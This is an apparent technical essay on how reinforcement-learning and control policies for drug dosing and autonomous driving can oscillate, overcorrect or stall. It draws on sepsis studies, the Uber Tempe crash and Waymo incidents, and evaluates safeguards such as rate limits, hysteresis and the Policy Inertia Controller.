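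A different risk with slow-acting drugs is that a controller may correct the same problem twice. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by a total of 2 mmol/L, spread evenly over four hours. Every hour, a controller checks glucose and gives enough insulin to bring the current reading down to 8 mmol/L, without accounting for insulin that is still working.

| Hour | Glucose (mmol/L) | Insulin given (units) |
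|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0 |

The first dose alone would have brought glucose to 8 by hour 4. The controller gives about twice as much and drives glucose far below 3.9, the bottom of the target range in the trial by Ying and colleagues. The example leaves out meals and the body's defences against low glucose, but it shows how overcorrection works. If the controller then waits until glucose is high again and repeats the doses, the patient's glucose will swing between high and low.

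A controller can be perfectly predictable and still leave the patient's glucose unstable if its state omits the insulin still active in the body. A policy that receives this information can hold back further doses. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (2026) lists a simulation of 30 patients with type 1 diabetes in which reinforcement learning cut the total time with low glucose to 6 days, from 4,610 days with conventional dosing methods.

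### A hazard analysis for vasopressors

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) began by mapping how a hospital would use a dosing policy, from sepsis screening to the nurse's adjustment of the drug. In their design, a doctor chooses a dose, then sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision. Recording the doctor's first choice lets researchers measure how much the recommendation influences the final decision.

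Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers then looked for hazards. They used a method called SHARD, which takes each step in a process and asks what would happen if its output were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They found six hazards in giving vasopressors:

- giving none when the patient needs it
- giving it unnecessarily
- giving the wrong vasopressor
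- giving the wrong dose
- changing the dose suddenly
- giving it late

The word "early" was left out because researchers still disagree about whether starting vasopressors sooner helps. A sudden change between two consecutive doses is a separate hazard from a wrong dose because each dose might be acceptable on its own.

Jia and colleagues listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose. Many are unrelated to reinforcement learning, such as a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's calculation error or test results from the wrong patient. Another is automation bias, in which a doctor accepts a sharp change because the computer recommended it. Five causes come from the model's design and training: missing information in the state, a crude reward, an unsuitable loss function (the error that training tries to reduce), poorly tuned settings and unsuitable training data. The team wrote a requirement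 for each of these, and an overall requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

They then tested the adapted deep Q-network on the records of 2,160 patients held out of training. The reward was mainly for survival to 90 days, with smaller rewards for earlier signs of recovery. The five vasopressor levels had median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute (mcg/kg/min). Doctors usually consider doses above 0.5 mcg/kg/min high. For each patient, the researchers found the largest change in dose from one step to the next and counted it as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 mcg/kg/min.

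The original policy made a sudden dose change in 35% of patients, compared with 3% for the clinicians. Jia and colleagues then included the change from the previous dose in the state and added a term to the loss function that penalizes sudden changes. The modified policy made a sudden change in 8% of patients.

The table combines these results with figures from the 2020 paper, which describes the same modification in more detail. The estimated values come from off-policy evaluation, which uses existing records to estimate how a different policy would perform.

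| Policy | Patients with a sudden change | Share of time recommending or giving vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The modification removed about three quarters of the original policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians. Smoother dosing may be less effective, or the estimate may have overstated the original policy's advantage. The records alone are not enough to determine which.

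### Is 8% close to clinicians' practice?

Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy met their requirement. The modification cut the number of patients with sudden changes by 77.5%, which closed most of the gap with the clinicians. But the policy still made sudden changes in nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did, and the difference of 110 patients out of 2,160 is much too large to be due to chance. The requirement doesn't define "close" with a number, so the researchers had to judge the result after seeing it. The policy would have failed if they had chosen a limit beforehand of, for example, no more than 4% of patients.

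The measure is also narrow. If each dose level is represented by its median, only a move between the lowest and highest levels exceeds the 0.75 threshold. A move from 0.04 to 0.786 is a nearly twentyfold increase, but the difference of 0.746 falls just below the threshold. A policy could therefore score better by replacing jumps from zero with jumps from a very small dose. The count also treats a patient with one sudden change the same as a patient whose dose jumps throughout the stay, although the second patient faces the hazard many times. Counting every large change, at several thresholds, would show whether the modified policy doses more smoothly.

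The clinicians' figure is also uncertain. If the model kept the four-hour steps of the design it was adapted from, a recorded jump from 0 to 0.786 could be several smaller increases made within those hours. Clinicians' true rate of abrupt changes would then be below 3%. A nurse could likewise carry out the policy's large recommended change in stages. Jia and colleagues note that nurses usually make the adjustments at the bedside, following more general instructions from doctors.

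Some sudden changes may also be right. A patient whose blood pressure collapses may need a high dose immediately, and the records do not show which of the 60 clinician cases or 170 policy cases were emergencies. A clinician would have to review the individual cases to find out. Matching the clinicians' overall rate of sudden changes would not make the policy safe if it made them in the wrong patients. Formal checks of sepsis policies can cover states that never appear in a test set, but they also need a medically sensible definition of an unsafe change.

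### A penalty that may not train anything

It is also unclear why the modified policy improved. The penalty in the loss function is

λ₂ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

where V is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the recommended dose, the program takes the argmax of the estimated values, meaning the action with the highest value.

This causes a problem for gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. A tiny change in the weights slightly alters the estimated values but almost never changes which action ranks first. The recommended dose stays the same, so the penalty does too, and its gradient is zero. At the exact point where two actions swap places, the penalty can jump, and there is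 no gradient. As written, the formula increases the loss after a sudden change, but its gradient can't train the network to avoid one.

Jia and colleagues gave the same formula in 2020, and neither paper explains how training dealt with this problem. Both describe the term as penalising the network's output values when the dose jumps. The public code may therefore work, for example by directly lowering the estimated value of the action that caused the jump. A more conventional approach would subtract the penalty from the reward. Q-learning could then learn to avoid sudden changes, provided the state included the previous dose.

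The implementation matters because Jia and colleagues made both modifications together and reported their combined effect. If the penalty did not influence training, the improvement came from the added state feature, run-to-run variation or both. Separating these explanations would require training several policies with each modification alone. The fall from 35% to 8% is large, but Lu and colleagues found that a vasopressor policy can change considerably when only the random starting point changes.

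### Different doses from the same records

Lu and colleagues used the first 72 hours of intensive care records from 7,956 patients with sepsis. They trained their dosing program five times in each of several set-ups. The repeated runs of the basic set-up showed the disagreement about vasopressors described earlier. The other set-ups tested choices that developers must make but medical knowledge often cannot settle.

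Shorter time steps let a policy respond faster, but they also give it more decisions to learn from the same number of patients, which can make the learned policy less stable. When Lu and colleagues lengthened the step from one hour to four, the program recommended vasopressors 40% more often. Leaving past treatment out of the state, the same kind of omission as in the insulin example, increased recommended vasopressor dosing by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and fluids by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1.

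They also compared LSTM and GRU, two standard neural networks for summarising a patient's history. With four-hour steps, the LSTM version recommended high vasopressor doses more often, while the GRU version recommended high fluid doses more often. The researchers found no medical or statistical reason to prefer either network. Rewards for long-term outcomes such as survival also produced more variation between runs than rewards for short-term improvement, which is a difficulty for developers because they ultimately want to improve long-term survival.

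Only the repeated runs measure run-to-run variation, because changing the time step or the network changes the method itself. However, the two effects are hard to separate in this study, because Lu and colleagues generally compared set-ups by picking the run with the highest estimated value from each group of five. Some of the apparent effect of a longer time step could therefore come from which run they picked.

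Their comparison probably understates how much the policies disagree about individual patients, because it adds up how often each policy recommends each of the 25 actions across all patients and times. Two policies that each recommend vasopressors 30% of the time would look identical by this measure even if they recommended them for different patients.

Lu and colleagues suggest finding situations where policies from many set-ups agree and asking clinicians to review those recommendations. That would remove much of the arbitrary variation, but not the errors that the policies share. In patients with less severe organ failure, both the LSTM and GRU versions were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. In the most severely ill patients, doctors often gave the maximum doses of both treatments, while the programs rarely did. Lu and colleagues consider this pattern clearly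 harmful and suspect that the programs were extrapolating to treatments that appear rarely in the records.

### Variation between runs in 2026

Newer methods still have this problem. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a policy to run simulated early-stage cancer trials, which look for the highest dose patients can tolerate. After each group of three patients, the policy lowers the dose, keeps it or raises it by one level. This rules out large jumps, but different training runs can still produce different policies.

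Five training runs with the same settings produced policies that reached the correct final dose in 53.8% to 58.1% of simulated trials. Yuan tested each policy on 5,000 trials, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance variation in the test trials is unlikely to explain the range. The runs differed even though training appeared to be complete, as the score had stopped improving well before the end.

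Harm varied more between runs than accuracy did. With a slower learning rate, accuracy averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, or 3% of the average. The simulated trials averaged 7.0 cases of serious side effects, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs, or about 17% of the average. A developer who compared only accuracy could miss how much the policies differ in the number of patients they would harm.

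Many studies still provide no way to measure such variation. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano et al., 2026) builds simulated patients from clinical records and compares policies that act at fixed times with policies that choose when to act next. Whether flexible timing helped depended on how the policy was trained. In a test on ten simulated patients with low blood pressure, policies trained for one individual kept pressure above the safe minimum 78% of the time with fixed timing and 96% with flexible timing. Policies trained on groups of similar patients did so 77% of the time with fixed timing and 62% with flexible timing.

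These results support Lu and colleagues' finding that the timing of decisions matters. But in their main sepsis experiments, Wang and colleagues trained each policy from a single random starting point, and the spreads they report are differences between patients. A small difference between two methods in such a study might disappear or reverse if the researchers retrained both. Yuan's results suggest that five runs are enough to reveal a problem, but not to estimate how bad the worst run in a hundred would be.

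### Doctors disagree too

A defender of these policies could reply that doctors also treat similar patients differently. Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, note that fluid and vasopressor treatment varies widely. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, note that there is no universally agreed treatment for sepsis. Several treatments may be about equally good. If so, the action gap is small, and two training runs that recommend different doses might both be acceptable. Randomised trials give this view some support. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of a study that used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, notes that earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths.

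This is a reasonable explanation for some of the disagreement that Lu and colleagues found, but they showed only that the policies had similar estimated values. When a policy recommends treatments that doctors rarely gave, the records contain little evidence about what would happen, so two policies can look equally good only because there is too little data to distinguish them. Lu and colleagues saw the similar values as a cause for concern.

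If the disputed treatments are equally good for every patient, a better way of choosing between them will save few lives, which weakens the case for using reinforcement learning at all. Supporters of learned policies usually argue that the best treatment differs from patient to patient. The Bottom Line mentions a similar criticism of the vasopressin trials, that deciding when to start the drug for each patient individually might show a benefit the trials missed. If that is right, two policies with the same average results may not be equally good for a patient they disagree about.

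These studies don't show whether the learned policies vary more than doctors do, because the clinician figures that Jia and Lu report combine the decisions of many doctors, each treating different patients. A fair comparison would give the same cases to several doctors and several trained policies, then measure how often the doctors disagree with each other and how often the policies do. If the policies disagreed no more often than the doctors, variation between training runs would be a weaker objection to using the policies as advisers.

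Switching between two equally good treatment plans may be dangerous. Suppose one trained policy supports a patient's blood pressure mainly with norepinephrine and another mainly with fluids, and patients do equally well under either. If a hospital installs the second policy while a patient is receiving 0.786 mcg/kg/min of norepinephrine under the first, the recommended dose may fall to zero. Even if each policy is steady on its own, following the new one immediately would cause the sudden drop that Jia and colleagues identified as a hazard. A doctor taking over from a colleague can see the current dose and reduce it gradually. A dosing policy will do the same only if its state includes the current dose and its training or a separate limit discourages large changes.

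## Why are unstable decisions dangerous on the road?

Reinforcement learning has gone further in driving than in medicine, partly because a program can crash repeatedly in simulation. Most developers begin with imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to copy recorded human driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) explains the main weakness of this method. The recordings contain few situations outside normal driving, so a small error can take the car into a situation the network was not trained on, where it makes larger errors. Collecting more recordings does not remove the problem. In reinforcement learning, the program trains on the results of its own mistakes.

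### How developers use reinforcement learning in driving

Reinforcement learning is often used to refine a planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, after imitation learning. *AXE* (2026) describes a planner that first learns from driving logs and then practises in a simulator with PPO, which discourages large changes in the policy. The simulated drive ends immediately if the car collides with something or leaves the road. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) concentrates on scenes that the imitation-trained planner handles badly. In one experiment, half of the 1,512 moments chosen for reinforcement learning came before that planner crashed, left the drivable area or stalled.

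Another use is self-play, in which one policy drives all the cars in a simulation and learns by interacting with copies of itself. The surrounding traffic improves as the policy does, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. Gigaflow, a self-play system published in 2025, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). Rowe and colleagues, some of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, adapted Gigaflow's method to train a "teacher" network that receives the exact position of every object. They then trained a second network to copy the teacher using only camera images.

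Less is known about the software in cars on public roads. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, says it uses reinforcement learning in training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a safety check that runs while the car drives. In *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of that post, bengravell could only presume that the check is not learned. Waymo has not disclosed how much of any decision comes from reinforcement learning, imitation or fixed rules, so when one of its cars makes a mistake, outsiders usually can't tell whether reinforcement learning contributed. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on an NVIDIA driving model, reports a demonstration in a real vehicle, but that is much weaker evidence than a commercial service.

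### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

Investigators traced the crash to the way the software classified objects and predicted their movements, to fixed rules about braking, and to a distracted operator whom Uber did not supervise properly. The crash was not a failure of reinforcement learning, but it is relevant here because the software kept changing its classification of what it was detecting while the car continued driving.

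The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its typical goal, such as following a lane, and from its tracking history, the record of where it had been. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier history. An object without a history had no measurable velocity, so the software usually predicted it would stay still.

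| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
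| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far across for that plan to work, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. This triggered "action suppression", a one-second period in which the software delayed braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, received no alert when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software also planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

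The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from its speed of about 20 m/s, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then, its sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away, and it covered most of that distance during the one-second delay.

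A steady classification alone might not have saved her, because a stable prediction based on the wrong label would still have been wrong. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to use the tracking history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

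The car's behaviour also hardly changed while the predictions were switching, and its speed stayed between 43 and 45 mph until the final second or so. Chen and colleagues' measure of action oscillation, which counts how often the action changes, would have shown almost nothing wrong. A test engineer would have needed to look at the classifications and predictions as well as the braking commands.

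Even late braking would have helped. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber's software switched Volvo's system off whenever Uber's software was driving.

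Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### What a second of indecision costs

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. If it brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

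v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 metres

A one-second delay before braking therefore nearly doubles the stopping distance, from 16 to 30 metres. The table shows what happens if a pedestrian is standing exactly 16 metres ahead.

| Delay before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m | 0 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 17 m | 15 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 23 m | 33 km/h |
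| 1 s | 30 m | 46 km/h |

A one-second delay leaves the car only about two metres in which to brake, so it reaches the pedestrian at almost its original speed. At lower speeds, the delay accounts for a larger share of the stopping distance. At 30 km/h, the car needs 6 metres to brake but travels 8 metres during a second of indecision.

Switching back and forth has a similar effect. The simulated car in Chae and colleagues' study chose a braking level every tenth of a second. If such a car alternated between braking at 6 m/s² and not braking, its average deceleration would be 3 m/s², and it would take about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h. That is slightly farther than if it waited a full second and then braked steadily at 6 m/s².

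### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

When a self-driving car cannot decide what to do, its usual fallback is to stop. On 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a surge in these requests, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

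Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual number, and at 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its taxi service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

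Some accounts misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is more than Waymo had in the area. Waymo also says the count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic jams, not just stops at dark traffic lights. The count therefore overstates how often a car was waiting for a decision, but Waymo has not published a separate count of those cases.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

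KQED also reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. But if all 829 cars in the affected area needed help at the same moment, and each request took an operator one minute, the operators would need about 12 minutes to answer them all. This assumes that all 70 were on duty and that no cars elsewhere needed help.

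Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one car at a broken traffic light, but hundreds of cars running the same software can all need it at once. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in the right order. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

None of these accounts identifies reinforcement learning as the cause. The cars kept waiting rather than switching between actions, so their behavior was stable, but it became more harmful the longer it lasted. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively" and make fewer requests. Like adding the previous dose to the state of a sepsis policy, this lets the car distinguish two situations that used to look the same. It doesn't help with situations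 that nobody has anticipated. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo again paused its San Francisco service in November 2026, after several cars failed to navigate flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

Making cars more decisive carries its own risk. In the same month, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they had gone ahead when they should have stopped. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that three cars drove into a closed construction area on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic the next day. The state had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made corrections. Soon after the ban, Waymo recalled its cars over how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections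 where people direct traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A developer who measured only how long cars hesitate would have missed these failures.

### When two drivers wait for each other

Other road users act on what they expect a car to do next. A pedestrian may step out because an approaching car is slowing down, and the driver behind leaves a gap that assumes no sudden stop. If the car brakes, speeds up and brakes again, both may act on a decision the car has already reversed. The NTSB's report lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode in the roughly 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The list does not show how often the test car's braking surprised the other driver.

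Two cars can also get stuck because each is responding sensibly to the other. Suppose they meet at a gap wide enough for only one. If one goes and the other waits, both get through. If both wait, neither moves, and if both go, they have to brake hard or they collide. Two copies of the same deterministic policy, facing each other in exactly mirrored positions, always make the same choice, so they can wait forever even if the model is frozen and its actions don't oscillate.

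Adding some randomness breaks the tie, but reducing the risk that both cars go makes them wait longer. If each car independently goes with probability 0.5 at each step, there is a 50% chance that exactly one goes and a 25% chance that both do. If the probability is 0.1, both go only 1% of the time, but neither moves 81% of the time. Over repeated attempts, the chance that both go before exactly one does falls from one in three to about one in nineteen, while the average wait for either car to move rises from 1.3 steps to 5.3. A rule such as giving way to the car on the right avoids this trade-off if both cars follow it.

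Learning can make the problem worse. Suppose each driver expects the other to repeat their last action. After both have waited, both decide to go at the next encounter and have to brake hard, so the time after that, both wait again. This cycle can continue forever, even though either driver's reasoning would work if the other's behavior stayed the same. If the drivers took turns adapting, they would settle immediately, with one going and the other waiting. The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning does not cover two drivers who learn at the same time, because the probability of each next state changes as the other driver learns.

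Policies trained by self-play may also learn behaviour that works with copies of themselves but confuses people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around human drivers and fail to coordinate with them safely. It adds a model of human driving to the training and rewards the policy for behaving like that model. *TerraZero* notes that this limits how far the policies drift as they adapt to one another, but requires developers to maintain the separate model.

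Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found several of these problems when they tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results. They trained their policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them, and tested them in the CARLA simulator. The car became blocked in 17% of the test scenarios. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, and the two cars braked in time but then did nothing to get past each other. At other times it stopped in the middle of a tight turn although it had room to finish, or began to turn, met stopped vehicles and went back to the main road.

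The same policies had learned at least one consistent habit that no other driver would expect. The training simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

Similar standoffs happen on real roads. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a Tesla robotaxi that got stuck after a Waymo car turned into the wrong lane. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* mentions a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential street, so running the same company's software does not guarantee that cars can agree on who goes first. Neither report establishes how the software made its decisions.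 Waymo is aware that excessive caution can cause problems, and Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can replay a scene to test whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding.

### A robot that kept hitting obstacles

Moving obstacles can prevent training from settling on a safe policy, even when the obstacles themselves do not learn. Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, tested this on a deliberately easy problem. A simulated robot had to stay near the centre of a 3 by 3 metre square while avoiding up to three round obstacles, each a metre wide. The robot could change its velocity instantly and move at up to 2 m/s in each direction, while the obstacles could move at no more than 1 m/s. The robot received a small penalty for being away from the centre and a large one for overlapping with an obstacle.

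The robot, trained with PPO, learned quickly when the obstacles stood still but needed at least ten times as much experience when they moved. On a logarithmic scale, some of the five training runs were still improving very slowly at 40 million steps, while others seemed stuck, although the original learning curves looked flat after 5 million. At ten steps a second, 40 million steps is about 46 days of continuous practice. The robot still had a hard collision, defined as an overlap of more than 20%, every five to ten minutes. Extending training to as many as 120 million steps with more cautious settings helped only a little.

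Andersson and Doherty then looked for causes in even simpler problems. PPO tries out new behaviour by adding random noise to its actions, but this noise has to shrink towards zero for the policy to converge, because a random movement near an obstacle can cause a collision. When they added randomness to the robot's own motion, however, training with little exploration noise became much slower. In another test, they started the robot close to a bad position from which small changes in behaviour would not lead to a better one. It settled there in four out of five runs, even with a lot of noise.

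The study covers one algorithm on a toy problem, and the researchers acknowledge that a more exhaustive search of the algorithm's settings might have worked. A safe policy probably existed, since networks trained by imitation had handled harder versions of the task.

Later work has shown that PPO can do much better with far more experience. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) used PPO to train up to 64 cars at once, though it still described the best reinforcement learning drivers as far less reliable than people. Gigaflow's cars, also reported in 2025, drove 3 million kilometres between incidents. Even allowing for the difference between the tasks, that is far better than a collision every few minutes. Slow convergence in 2019 was therefore not a permanent barrier to training a competent driver in simulation. But Gigaflow's cars drove among copies of themselves,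 which are easier to prepare for than human traffic.

The attempt by Sisask and colleagues suggests that such results are also hard to repeat. They trained two policies on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, but these scored between 17 and 30 on CARLA's driving tests, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. The 57-year policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, but lost many points for breaking traffic rules and leaving its route. They used smaller networks and a different map, so the gap in scores does not measure run-to-run variation.

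### When switching is correct

A developer could object that a car should change its plans often. Rowe and colleagues describe the normal procedure, in which the software plans a path several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again with the latest sensor readings. If a child runs into the road, the old plan is useless, and a car that kept following it for consistency would be more dangerous than one that switched. The Tempe crash supports this objection, because the plan to steer around Herzberg was reasonable when the software made it but would no longer have worked 0.3 seconds later.

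Planning less often would reduce switching but add delay. In training, the *AXE* planner makes two decisions a second, although its simulator runs at ten steps a second. Deciding less often saves computing time and makes it easier to learn which decisions led to a good result. If a car on the road decided that rarely and a hazard appeared just after one decision, the car could not respond until the next, half a second later. At 50 km/h, a car that would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian would hit them at 33 km/h.

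The objection is right about replanning, but it does not justify switches that have no cause on the road. Developers can identify these by replaying a recorded scene many times with small, realistic errors added to the sensor readings. If the car brakes in half of the replays and continues in the other half, sensor noise is determining its action, whereas if it brakes every time the child runs out and continues every time the road is clear, it is responding to the road. Even a justified switch can come too late, so the test should also record how far the car is from the hazard when it commits to braking. A policy can avoid some unnecessary switches by keeping its current action unless another is clearly better, but it needs an exception for emergencies. Without one, it will introduce the same kind of delay that Uber built into its test car.

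## How can decisions be kept within bounds while a system runs?

A frozen policy no longer learns, but it can still switch abruptly between actions or choose a dangerous one. Engineers can add safeguards that work while the system runs. Smoothing limits how quickly actions change, a shield replaces actions that would break a safety rule, and a fallback takes over when the system cannot decide safely. Each safeguard relies on assumptions about the patient or the traffic and can cause harm when those assumptions are wrong.

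### Limiting how fast an action can change

The simplest safeguard is a cap on the action, such as a maximum dose or deceleration. A cap does not prevent oscillation, because a policy can still alternate between zero and the maximum. A rate limit limits how much the action can change from one step to the next.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h chooses every tenth of a second between not braking and braking at 6 m/s², and sensor noise makes it alternate between the two. With a rate limit of 0.5 m/s² per step, the deceleration only varies between 0 and 0.5 m/s², which passengers would barely feel. But when a pedestrian steps out and the policy selects full braking, the deceleration takes 1.2 seconds to reach 6 m/s². The table shows what happens if the pedestrian is 16 metres away, the distance the car would need to stop without the rate limit.

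| Largest change per step | Deceleration while the policy alternates | Stopping distance in an emergency | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 to 6 m/s² | 16 m | 0 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 0 to 2 m/s² | 17 m | 15 km/h |
| 1 m/s² | 0 to 1 m/s² | 19 m | 23 km/h |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0 to 0.5 m/s² | 23 m | 34 km/h |

The tightest limit can also hide a problem. If a policy calls for full braking half the time, its commands average 3 m/s², but the car delivers only 0.25 m/s². If the policy alternates because of uncertain detection of a person in the road, the limit leaves the car barely braking when someone may be there.

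Engineers could let the braking rise immediately and limit only how fast it falls. The car would then stop in time. But after a false alarm lasting a single step, the brakes would take more than a second to release, which would slow the car by 14 km/h and force the driver behind to react.

Dosing policies make decisions less often than driving policies, so limiting the change per decision can make them respond far too slowly. Suppose a sepsis policy may raise a vasopressor by at most 0.1 mcg/kg/min every four hours. A patient whose blood pressure collapses would wait 16 hours after the first increase to reach 0.5 mcg/kg/min. A limit on the change per minute would make more sense, as long as a clinician can override it.

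### Keeping the current action unless another is clearly better

With hysteresis, the system keeps its current action until another action's estimated value is higher by a set margin. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.2, the estimated difference between two actions can be wrong by up to 0.4. A margin of 0.4 therefore prevents these errors alone from switching the system back and forth.

However, the margin can keep the system on the wrong action. In the earlier example, action A was worth 10.0 and action B was worth 9.9. With a margin of 0.4, a system that starts with B never switches to A, so it receives no reward. B's value of 9.9 was correct only if the system chose A at the next step.

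Any smoothing that engineers add after training can cause this mismatch, because the values describe the original policy while the system follows a different one. Training with the smoothing in place avoids the mismatch, but the state must then include the last action, such as the previous dose in the modified sepsis policy.

### The Policy Inertia Controller

The Policy Inertia Controller, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, learns when to repeat the last action. It combines an ordinary policy, called the policy core, with a second network that sets the weight μ:

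π(a | s, a′) = μ(s, a′) × [a = a′] + (1 − μ(s, a′)) × π_core(a | s)

The left-hand side is the probability of choosing action a in state s when the last action was a′. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. If μ is 0.9, the system repeats its last action 90% of the time and otherwise follows the core. Training alternates between improving the core and adjusting μ to improve the combined policy's performance.

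Chen and colleagues prove that for any core, some value of μ neither increases switching nor reduces reward. Setting μ to 0 always meets this condition because it leaves the core unchanged, so the theorem does not guarantee any smoothing. The evidence that the method helps comes from experiments.

The driving experiments used four simulated tasks: changing lanes, merging, crossing an intersection and driving on a two-way road. The researchers trained each method five times. Their curves show that the same learning algorithm switched actions much less often with the controller than without it, while earning about the same reward. On the two-way road, the reduction was larger when they doubled the number of vehicles. In one recorded drive, the controller kept the car going straight when the core proposed an unnecessary lane change, but allowed a necessary one 12 steps later.

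They also tried subtracting 0.05 from the reward whenever the action changed. This reduced switching on the two-way road but backfired at the intersection, where rewards were rare. They suspect the penalty distorted the original reward and led training to a poor policy.

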